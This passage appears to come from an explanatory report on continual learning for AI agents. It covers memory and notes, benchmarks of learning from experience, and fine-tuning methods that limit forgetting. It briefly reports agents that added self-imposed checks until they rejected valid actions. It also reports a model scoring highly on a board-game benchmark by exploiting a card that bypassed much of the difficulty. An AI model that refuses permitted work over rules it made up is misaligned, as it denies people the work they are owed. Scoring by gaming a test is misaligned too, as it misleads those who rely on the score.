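Yu and colleagues also let agents revise their working procedures after difficult customer-service tasks. The agents added so many checks that they sometimes rejected valid actions. On simple tasks, agents using the revised procedures succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the researchers limited changes to what had already worked. Those figures compare two methods of revision, so they don't measure how much the agents forgot.

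### What text can hardly carry

The remedies for these failures are fairly clear: keeping the original records, stating where each lesson applies, and protecting the useful ones. Skills that people can't fully put into words are harder to preserve in notes. A jeweller sees at once that the prongs on a ring are badly shaped, but a note saying "check the prongs" would not have enabled Fable 5 to notice that its own were crude. An experienced accountant may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why. She can write down a few warning signs, but her judgement also depends on the thousands of invoices she has seen.

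Patel compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The next student gets written instructions about what went wrong, but however good the instructions are, nobody gets to practise.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills help mainly by keeping agents to a reliable procedure, which accounted for 65.7% of the effects it classified. Supplying facts accounted for only 4.5%. This suggests skill files mostly help a model organise abilities it already has.

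One reply is that a context can hold examples as well as advice. The accountant could give the assistant several hundred past invoices, marked as sound or suspicious, and the model might pick up a pattern she had never put into words. The strong results from full histories make this plausible. The extra length need not be a serious obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues found that padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. A skill folder can also include a program that makes up for poor perception, such as one that measures the prongs in a 3D file.

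This reply is most convincing when the model can already detect the relevant differences or a program can measure them. Otherwise, more examples may not help. Space is also limited. If the accounts assistant produces 50,000 tokens of records a day, it will fill a 512,000-token window in about ten days. Notes of 500 tokens a day would fit for about four years of working days, but the assistant would have to leave out 99% of the record and correctly judge which 1% it will need.

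## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

To test whether an agent's notes help, researchers measure the gain, which is the difference between the agent's scores with and without its experience. Scores over time aren't enough, because a strong model can score well without learning anything, and an agent that learns a lot may have flat scores if its tasks get harder.

### Measuring the gain

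Suppose an agent has worked through 30 problems and then scores 0.55 on a new set. With an empty memory, it scores 0.40 on the same set. Its gain is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. Hard problems lower both scores, so their difficulty largely cancels out.

Raw gains are hard to compare, because an agent that scores 0.90 without experience can gain at most 0.10. The normalised gain divides by the room for improvement:

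normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

With a maximum score of 1, the agent's normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%, which means that experience has closed a quarter of the gap between its starting score and a perfect one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure from research on teaching, where it was used to compare physics courses.

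A large gain can also come from a very low starting score, so an employer would need to know the score as well as the gain. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, estimating patients' survival, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had both the largest gain and the lowest score of 12 systems. Its total was −0.78 with its notes and about −1.58 without them.

### Six tasks with a hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, has 301 problems in six sequences. Agents fix bugs in two code libraries, map radio channels, forecast furniture sales, estimate survival from a fictional disease, play poker and answer questions about a database. The problems in each sequence share a structure the agent has to discover, such as a poker opponent who never folds. Conditions also change as the agent works through the problems. Two or three experts reviewed each task to make sure it was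 realistic and that experience should help.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 trial queries before each answer. A correct answer earns 1 − (queries used / 15), and a wrong one earns nothing. The database is deliberately confusing. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent that remembers these details might need one query and earn 0.93, while one that has to rediscover them might need three and earn 0.80.

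After question 20, the database changes. For example, the electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that relies on its notes can run the same query as before, get no error message and report an outdated price.

Claude Code did best on this task. Running on Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 0.55 per question with its experience and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

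The highest average normalised gain across all six tasks was 25.4%, achieved by Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its context. Asawa and colleagues' figures for each task imply a normalised gain of about 71% in furniture forecasting but only 3% in poker. Without the furniture task, the average would be about 16%.

Five of the systems used the same model, GPT-5.4, so their results give the best comparison of memory designs. The table includes the figures that Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard listed on 25 November:

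| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, which stores short facts | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with compaction | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Self-edited notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

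Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform most of them, but Mem0 gained about as much as plain context in the paper and more on the leaderboard. The margins of error are wide enough that either of the two could be better.

The true uncertainty is larger than the published margins, because Asawa and colleagues usually ran each system five times with memory but only once without it. In poker, the five GPT-5.4 systems played the same 120 hands without memory of earlier hands and won between 65 and 142 big blinds (the game's betting unit). Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the harnesses, but one lucky or unlucky run without memory could noticeably change a system's gain.

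The leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November. The newest model among them was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. No human baseline exists yet, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the tasks. Without one, it is unclear whether a normalised gain of 25% is less than a competent person would achieve.

Asawa and colleagues abbreviate their benchmark's name to CL-Bench, but it is unrelated to CL-bench, a test from Tencent and Fudan University. According to Epoch AI, the Tencent test gives a model unfamiliar material, such as a fictional legal system, and problems to solve using that material. This measures learning from supplied documents, so a model can do well without remembering anything from one task to the next.

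### Losing old lessons and missing new ones

An agent can have a low gain because it forgets old lessons or because it is slow to learn new ones. Asawa and colleagues separated the two by dividing each sequence into stretches with constant conditions, such as the periods before and after the database changed. On the first problem of a new stretch, an agent can rely only on what it learned earlier, so they count any gain there as stability and gains on the remaining problems as plasticity. The two parts add up to the normalised gain.

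Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new conditions. Claude Code and the systems with full histories adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gains came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

Each part counts in proportion to the number of problems it covers, so a small stability share can mean that an agent had few chances to show stability. The database task, for example, has only one question immediately after the change, and a perfect answer to it would add only about 2.5 percentage points to an agent's normalised gain on that task.

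In the agents' records, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. For example, an agent might go on wrongly assuming that electronics prices were in dollars.

Some agents made the opposite mistake and overreacted to the latest result. In the furniture task, one agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After its score fell to 0.936, the agent decided it had underestimated the same product and predicted that sales would grow about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The underlying growth rates in this task never change, so several years of sales would have been a better guide than the last score.

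In the survival task, an agent had useful information and didn't apply it. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The fifteenth study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had included them. The agent decided that those groups didn't apply to this study, gave all 28 the same estimates, and received almost no credit for them. A larger memory would not have helped, because the agent already had the evidence from the earlier studies.

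### Linked assignments and the missing control

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 ladders, each with five assignments from the same job. In one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and then writes a notice for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its harness can carry notes and skills between assignments and between ladders.

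The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. These scores understate how well it did on the levels it attempted, because an agent that fails a level can't attempt the rest of that ladder, and the levels it never reaches count as failures. Opus 5 completed the first level of 103 ladders, the second of 68, the third of 47, the fourth of 40 and the fifth of 28. In total, it passed 286 of the 378 levels it attempted, or about 76%. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the later levels it reached belonged to ladders on which it was already doing well.

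To pass a level, an agent must also satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The grader, a language model with tools, matched human judgements on 96.9% of items. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of correct items at random, a flawless submission would pass about 42% of the time. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, so the grader can't be rejecting correct items that often. Still, even a small error rate per item could lower the scores considerably.

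Those results came from a trial in which agents received feedback after a failure and could revise their work once. The feedback identified the general area of the fault but not the specific error. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points over a trial that allowed one submission and gave no feedback. Opus 5 rose from 42.2% to 47.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 27.0% to 40.2%, while one system scored slightly lower.

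A second attempt helps even if the agent learns nothing, so this improvement isn't necessarily evidence of learning. An agent that passes a level 60% of the time would pass it 84% of the time with two independent attempts. To show how much the feedback contributed, the trial would need another group of agents that could resubmit without feedback.

The main results also lack a no-memory control. The CLE Team describes one that would reset the harness to its original state before each ladder and keep everything else the same. Without it, the low scores may reflect difficult assignments, poor learning or both. That control would measure only what agents carry between ladders. To measure learning within a ladder, researchers would have to erase the agent's notes before each level but keep the files it had already produced.

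*SCLATE* (2026), which includes a no-memory control, compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models over 346 rounds. For every model, each form of memory scored higher than the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Whether earlier tasks help with later ones

An agent can't benefit much from experience if its tasks have little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) therefore uses task sequences designed so that agents can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. Clear differences between memory systems appeared mostly on the designed sequences. On ordinary sequences and on tasks outside the sequence, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

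This helps to explain the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, where an agent improved on repeated tasks but not on new ones. It also makes high gains harder to interpret. If researchers arrange the tasks so that earlier work is useful, their results show that an agent can reuse a lesson, but not how often it could do so in an ordinary job. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and field.

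Remembering a fact is also easier than using it well. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests models on news events, changes to software and the histories of individual users. It covers six abilities. For an accounts assistant that has learned that the financial year begins in April, they would be roughly:

- recalling the rule when someone asks for it
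- replacing it if the company moves the start to July
- recognising an indirect reference to it, such as "the date the auditors asked about"
- combining it with other knowledge, for example to work out which quarter includes Christmas
- applying it when a request for a summary doesn't mention it
- admitting that it doesn't know when a subsidiary's year begins

ImprintBench exposed systematic failures both in systems that look up stored text and in systems that train on new information. Changing a model's weights therefore isn't enough to make it use what it has learned.

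### Changing the context or the weights

Asawa and colleagues tested only systems with fixed weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the text in the model's context. Four train its weights. These include SDFT, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The other two compress information into small additions or temporary changes to the model.

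The study tested four kinds of change, though it tried only two of the methods on the last:

| What changed | Changing the context | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using tools to finance to biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Individual facts, taken from Wikipedia revisions | GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged old ones | GRPO learned fewer new facts but kept the old ones |
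| Patterns in company reports from 2015 to 2020 | GEPA and ACE did worse on later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years |
| An email program, altered by the agent's own actions | ACE raised success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0%, on a smaller model |

Changing the weights worked better when the model had to build up a skill for later use. For example, one task was to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contained only a weak clue, so the model had to combine evidence from many of them. GEPA produced general advice about financial analysis, which didn't help with predictions for future years.

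Changing the context was the quickest way to learn a specific fact, because GEPA could add it to the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA's score on changed facts rose from 0.18 after the first set of revisions to 0.24 after the third. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because its method did not reward preserving them.

No method of training the weights was best on every test. SDFT worked well for building skills, but the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 as it was trained on the revised ones. GRPO worked better on the revisions, but the model got worse at predicting share prices, where bad predictions often earned rewards by luck. The choice of training method can matter as much as the choice between storing experience as text and training it into the weights.

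GEPA's losses may also be easier to fix than they look. The study used a single prompt that carried over from subject to subject, but a real harness could save the finance prompt and restore it for the next finance question. The program-repair agent that Cheng and colleagues tested likewise did better when it kept separate lessons for different kinds of task.

Two of the training results are weaker evidence than they seem. As the share-price training moved forward, fewer future years remained for testing, so the 62% depends on very little data. In the email program, the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successful work rather than from its own experience. It was also a different model from the one that used ACE, so those results can't show which method is better.

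The study supports changing a model's weights to teach it broad skills and weak patterns, at least for a small model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. A larger model might write better advice and follow it more reliably. None of these comparisons tests the leading commercial models with both kinds of update.

### Learning a game and remembering it

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game as it plays. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels draw on what it learned in earlier ones. People can solve every game, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

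The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for the model, both from 3 September: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from the harness. OpenAI's features probably raise the score by helping the model keep track of what it has already discovered.

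Both scores measure learning within a single game, so an agent could get a perfect score even if it forgot everything it had learned as soon as the game ended. They don't show whether Astra would remember anything useful if it played the same game a month later.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether agents retain lessons from one playthrough to the next. It uses a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, with up to 21 objectives in the part that agents play. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play it once. Agents play it ten times, but only the better of their last two attempts counts. The history of their attempts is too long for the context window, so agents have to rely on notes and summaries.

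To measure learning, Epoch also gives each model separate runs with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as possible immediately. The learning score is the result after ten playthroughs minus the result after two. In July, these scores were negative or within the margin of error of zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, or about 24% of the maximum, and other leading models had gained two to three. This is good evidence that agents with fixed weights have become better at learning from practice.

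An outside audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of useful strategies and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI chose not to make agents reorganise their notes, because it wanted to test whether they would do so unprompted. The learning scores may therefore understate what the same models could do in a better harness.

Epoch's results also complicate Asawa and colleagues' finding about plain context, because keeping more history helped some models and hurt others. Epoch compared a limit of 250,000 tokens before compaction with a limit close to the full context window. With the shorter limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

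High scores in this game don't always mean that an agent has learned much. Astra's first results were exceptionally high because it exploited a card that lets players avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch then banned it so that the test would depend on a wider range of skills.

Epoch also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and the published data include 13 of them. The best models now beat the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. Comparing how much people and agents learn is harder because people can't forget the game and start again. Epoch therefore compared people's last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger.

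Epoch also gave agents 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but the extra practice made little difference. It dropped the 18-playthrough runs in September, before it reported Opus 5.5's gain, so it is unclear whether that model, the most successful learner, would have kept improving after 10 playthroughs.

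## Updating a model's weights with less forgetting

Most of the agents in those tests learned by keeping notes. When a skill is too hard to write down, a developer can train it into the weights, but this may erase older skills. Replay reduces that risk by mixing old material into the new training data, and elastic weight consolidation does so by keeping important weights near their old values. Newer methods limit which weights training can change, or train the model on text close to what it would have written itself.

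### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses the same examples as ordinary fine-tuning, but it freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the network holds its weights in a grid of numbers, the matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where A and B are two much thinner matrices. If the layer takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The developer chooses r, called the rank. Training adjusts

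r(d_in + d_out)

numbers. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 16, that comes to 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 trained numbers, or 0.39% of the roughly 67 million in W. Training so few numbers takes less memory. The developer can also remove BA at any time to get the original model back, although the new skill goes with it.

A model can lose old skills even with more than 99% of its weights frozen, because BA can change the layer's response to old inputs as well as new ones. With a rank of 1, A measures how strongly an input points in one direction, and B adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion. If inputs from an old task also point partly in that direction, their outputs change too, and LoRA doesn't limit how much. In the two-weight example, training on task B moved only one weight, but the answer on task A went from 2 to 4.

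Large models show the same problem. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, stored the contents of a language textbook in LoRA adapters. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 54.7% with a 0.15-gigabyte adapter and 45.3% with a 1.06-gigabyte one. A smaller adapter does less damage but has less room for new material. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, which found that LoRA both forgets less and learns less than full fine-tuning.

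### Staying close to the original outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the best predictor of forgetting is how far training moves a model's outputs on the new task. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P(y) is the probability the original model gives an output y, Q(y) is the probability the trained model gives it, and the sum covers all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. It becomes large when the trained model has almost stopped producing something that the original often produced.

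Suppose the accounts assistant has to label a train fare. "Travel" and "Transport" are both acceptable, and "Office supplies" is wrong. Two kinds of training could each make the assistant right 90% of the time:

| Label | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on examples that say "Transport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Travel | 40% | 72% | 2% |
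| Transport | 10% | 18% | 88% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.51 | 1.79 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards either acceptable label. The model already produces "Travel" four times as often as "Transport", and in the ideal case both become more likely in the same proportion. In practice the more common answer may gain more, as the experiments on variety showed. Fine-tuning on someone else's examples makes the model stop using "Travel", even though that answer was acceptable. RL's Razor is the name for RL's tendency to find the solution nearest to the original model.

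Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples by training dozens of copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. They trained each copy to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Fine-tuning on examples could match those gains only with a loss on the benchmarks, which was largest when the new skill was mathematics.

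They looked for the cause in a much smaller network that could recognise pictures of digits and clothes. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for a picture of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%, which helps explain why freezing most of the weights does little to prevent forgetting. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

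Reducing forgetting did not require reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated the labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence, and ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the chemistry questions, rewarding correct answers worked about as well as rewarding them and penalising wrong ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

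Other evidence for the link is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and smaller KL divergences. But the correlation between forgetting and divergence was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. The paper estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

The two-weight model shows why the link can't be exact. Weights of (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same answer on task B, but only the second pair preserves the answer on A. A measure taken on B alone would be the same for both pairs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that they don't know how a change in outputs on a new task disrupts older knowledge.

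Training on a model's own outputs protects old skills by keeping the model close to the original, but that closeness may also be why reinforcement learning in Yue and colleagues' experiments didn't take models beyond what the base model could already do.

### Self-distillation

A demonstration can show a model something it would rarely produce by itself, but ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to imitate text it didn't write. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with on-policy training. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher has the demonstration in its context.

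Suppose the demonstration is a correct quarterly summary that starts in April:

1. The student sees only the request and writes its own summary, which might start in January.
2. The teacher receives the same request together with the demonstration.
3. The software goes through the student's summary token by token. At each point, student and teacher both give probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written so far. For the name of the first month, the student might give "April" 10% and the teacher 95%.
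4. Training adjusts the student's weights, all of them, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's. The cycle then repeats with another request.

The student's text is useful for training even when it is wrong, because the teacher's probabilities indicate how best to continue after a mistake such as "January". A model that only copied finished summaries would get no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

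Updating the teacher slowly is a compromise. With a fixed teacher, training was stable but results were worse, because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. When the student's current weights served as the teacher, small random changes fed back on themselves and training broke down.

Training should preserve old skills because the teacher stays close to the original model. In a tool-use test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding a demonstration to the context raised the success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

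Shenfeld and colleagues then trained this model on three skills separately. Before training, it averaged 65.5% on six tests of older abilities.

| New skill | Score before training | After fine-tuning | After SDFT | Older abilities after fine-tuning | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
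| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot less in every case. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill as soon as training moved on to the next.

SDFT still causes some damage that the averages don't show. After the chemistry training, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT, and to 35.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. In the earlier comparison on Qwen3-8B, SDFT also damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes SDFT as the option that most favours plasticity, because it treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution. A more cautious method could use them only as a direction for the update.

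To test how well a model learns new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct after SDFT, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger, 98% to 80%, on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. But the original model scored 91% and 100% on the two kinds of question with the right article in its context. So a developer who only needs to supply facts, and can find the right document each time, has little reason to change the weights.

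SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from its context. At 3 billion weights, the model was a poor teacher, and SDFT did worse on the chemistry questions than ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT did better by 4 percentage points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long.

The method also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't normally do so. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had no text, because they copied a teacher model that did have one. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely fixed this.

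For the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues took demonstrations from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and kept only those that reached the correct result. An office is more likely to supply a comment such as "our year starts in April" than a perfect summary for every request. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a version of the method, called SDPO, that can learn from such comments. According to *MulFeRL* (2026), the teacher in SDPO receives feedback on the student's answer, and the teacher's probabilities then guide the student token by token.

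### Sparse memory fine-tuning

SDFT trains every weight and relies on the training text to limit forgetting. Lin and colleagues instead tried to store new facts in weights that the model would rarely use for old material. They replaced part of one layer in their 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model reads only the few slots whose keys match best, and the values in those slots influence the output.

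Training every slot that the model reads still causes forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. Sparse memory fine-tuning trains only the slots that the new text uses heavily and other text seldom uses. To find them, Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula that search engines use to pick out a document's distinctive words. The score of slot i is

(c(i) / C) × ln((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

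where c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i in the new batch of text, and C is the number of reads of all slots in that batch. N is the number of background batches, which contain ordinary pretraining text, and n(i) is the number of those in which the model reads slot i. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches.

Suppose the model makes 10,000 reads on a new batch. It reads one slot 100 times, but it also reads that slot in 999 of the background batches, so the slot's score is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. It reads another slot 40 times in the new batch but in only 9 background batches, so its score is 0.004 × 4.6, or about 0.018. Training therefore changes the second slot and not the first.

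For each new fact, Lin and colleagues trained the model on a batch of paraphrases. At each step they changed only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots, a total of 512,000 numbers, or about as many as in two LoRA adapters of the size described earlier. After 1,000 facts, the score on the separate set of questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The model had learned at least as much as it did with the other two methods.

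The relative losses make the difference look larger than it was in absolute terms, because an ordinary version of the model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on these questions when training had barely changed it. The methods also used different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser that suited it best, but sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

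They repeated the comparison with 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, training on one passage at a time. All three methods could learn from this richer material about equally well, but sparse memory fine-tuning again caused much less forgetting.

One of the method's two main limitations is that the model needs a memory layer, which most models don't have. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such layers to an existing Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and report that the modified model learned new facts with little forgetting. They chose slots using a measure based on KL divergence, which favours tokens that are surprising compared with ordinary text.

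The other limitation is that the tests covered only facts, which a model could look up instead. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, though training 25 was enough for a question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*. A skill such as recognising a suspicious invoice may depend on many more, including slots that other skills use. The researchers hope to extend the method to coding and reasoning but have not shown that it works there.

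### Models that write their own training data

Lin and colleagues had to paraphrase each fact because a model learns little from one sentence repeated in the same words. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce suitable training material for itself. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The system fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the system compares five self-edits for each passage, keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write similar self-edits.

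| Training material for a single passage | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% |

Much of the benefit may come from the form of the training text. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4% without the outer loop. Two rounds of the outer loop raised this to 55.6%.

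In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights used self-edits to choose training settings for abstract puzzles. The outer loop raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with suitable settings.

The outer loop takes a lot of compute. Each round used 750 small training runs (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit) and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Learning another passage afterwards is much faster, since trying one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its context.

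SEAL has no special protection against forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each of eight updates. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. Some decline is expected, because the outer loop rewards a self-edit for teaching the latest passage and doesn't penalise it for damaging what the model learned before. Zweiger and colleagues propose adding such a penalty, among other remedies.

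### Compressing documents into a trained cache

Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train part of its context. When a model reads a document, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later tokens. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 128,000 tokens of context it takes up 84 gigabytes. The researchers replace it with a cartridge, a much smaller cache that they train until the model answers as though the whole document were in its context.

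Training a cartridge on the document's own text produced one that let the model recite the document but answer other questions badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore use a process they call self-study:

1. The model receives a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and writes a question or request about it and a reply.
2. A teacher copy of the model gives its probabilities for each token of this exchange with the piece of text in its context.
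3. A student copy does the same with only the cartridge.
4. Training changes the numbers in the cartridge to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Removing the cartridge restores the original model exactly. With the cartridge in place, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cartridge grew to nearly one gigabyte. A LoRA adapter of similar size reduced it to 45.3%.

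With cartridges, models answered questions about long documents as well as they did with the full text in context, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Cartridges could also store documents too long for the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues compressed a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material, into a cartridge for a Llama model that can read only 128,000 tokens at once. The model translated better with this cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context.

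Training a cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Reading the document in the ordinary way takes far less computation, so a cartridge is worth training only if people ask many questions about the same text. The accounts office might make one from last year's ledger, but making one to store a single correction would waste computation.

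A cartridge is produced by training, but in the (θ, s) notation it belongs to s, the state outside the weights. Training one therefore doesn't overwrite older skills, but someone has to decide which cartridge to load for each task. Joining cartridges might be a way to add material over time. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained two cartridges separately on company reports and joined them without further training, and the model could answer questions that needed both reports. These tests concern the contents of documents, so they don't show whether a cartridge could store a skill learned through practice.

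### Comparing the methods

| Method | New material | Successive updates tested | Largest language model | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, in Lin and colleagues' test | One fact at a time, with paraphrases | 1,000 facts | 1.3 billion weights | Text to learn from |
| Reinforcement learning, in *RL's Razor* | Repeated attempts at many problems | One skill | 3 billion | A check on each answer |
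| SDFT | One demonstration per request, with about 20,000 requests for the medical skill | Three skills | 14 billion, or 7 billion for successive skills | Good demonstrations |
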